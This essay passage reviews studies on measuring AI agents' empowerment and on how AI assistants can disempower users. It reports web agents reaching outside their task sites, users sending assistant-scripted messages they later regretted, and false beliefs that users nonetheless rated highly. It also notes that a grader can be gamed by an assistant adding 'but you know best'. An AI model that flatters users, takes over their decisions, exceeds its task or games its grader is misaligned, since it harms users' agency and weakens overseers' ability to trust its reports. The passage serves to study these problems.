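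The method worked in some settings. On a benchmark of web tasks, agents with more effective empowerment also earned more reward in three of the four kinds of site, although the comparison covered only four models. In a simulated airline's customer service, estimates for three versions of one model rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did performance. In a simulated shop, the smaller versions had higher estimates because they invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages that the method counted as influence. Another model scored well on a copy of the forum Reddit partly because 40% of its attempts went to external websites such as the real Reddit.

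These failures matter to anyone who wants to use such a figure to measure choices, because in each case the agent affected its surroundings in a way that didn't help with its task. Song and colleagues also note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, which is Sen's objection again.

In the experiment most relevant to Nora, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent first had to find a user name and password on a hidden page. One version of GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The agent's estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True effective empowerment cannot be negative on average, so the second figure reflects errors in the approximation. A monitor that tracks these estimates could alert Nora when her assistant gains access to something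 important, without anyone having to list every such event in advance.

But the figure doesn't measure whether Nora has gained or lost. If she gives the assistant her bank password, its influence rises. Her own may rise because the assistant now pays her bills, or fall because it pays some she would have disputed. An assistant that waits for her approval would probably have less influence than one that sends replies at once, but Nora would have more power over what people receive in her name. A company that used the agent's empowerment as evidence of the user's would therefore sometimes conclude that the user had gained when she had lost, or the reverse.

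### Satisfied users who have handed over their decisions

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of agency in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. The number of alternatives she has is not part of the definition. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values can therefore be empowered, although von Foerster's imperative would favour unlocking his cell.

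In one of their examples, a person values a forest and knows that a development would destroy it, but has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft the comment. If the draft misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she was right about both her values and the facts. Nora is in the same position whenever her assistant accepts an invitation that she would have declined.

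A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning signs that such a loss could occur. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human's rating was severe.

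Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. When people handed over their actions, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a ready-to-send message and the user appeared to send it unchanged.

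Judging by the transcripts, users in about one conversation in 5,500 had gone on to act against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, they had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their intuition. The true rate is probably higher, because users who regret a message have no particular reason to go back and tell Claude.

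The finding that users rate such conversations more highly comes from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumb up or down. It held for all three kinds of loss. The share of thumbs up was also above average where users had actually come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their values. This is probably because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people with a new false belief do not.

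This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations may not be typical, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some users may also have wanted to hand over a decision, and rightly so, since Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself. But the results undermine satisfaction as a test of whether an assistant has left people their choices. The same caution applies to the programmers' preference for the assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained. Nora will rate her assistant differently when it reports a full diary than after she reads what it sent.

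Companies have used ratings of this kind to train their assistants, usually through a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over his judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. They then generated 32 answers to each and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither favoured nor penalised such answers much.

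A developer could instead train against a grader that looks for disempowerment directly, but the grader in this study sometimes judged the same advice more favorably just because the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained with this grader might learn to add the phrase and keep making decisions for the user.
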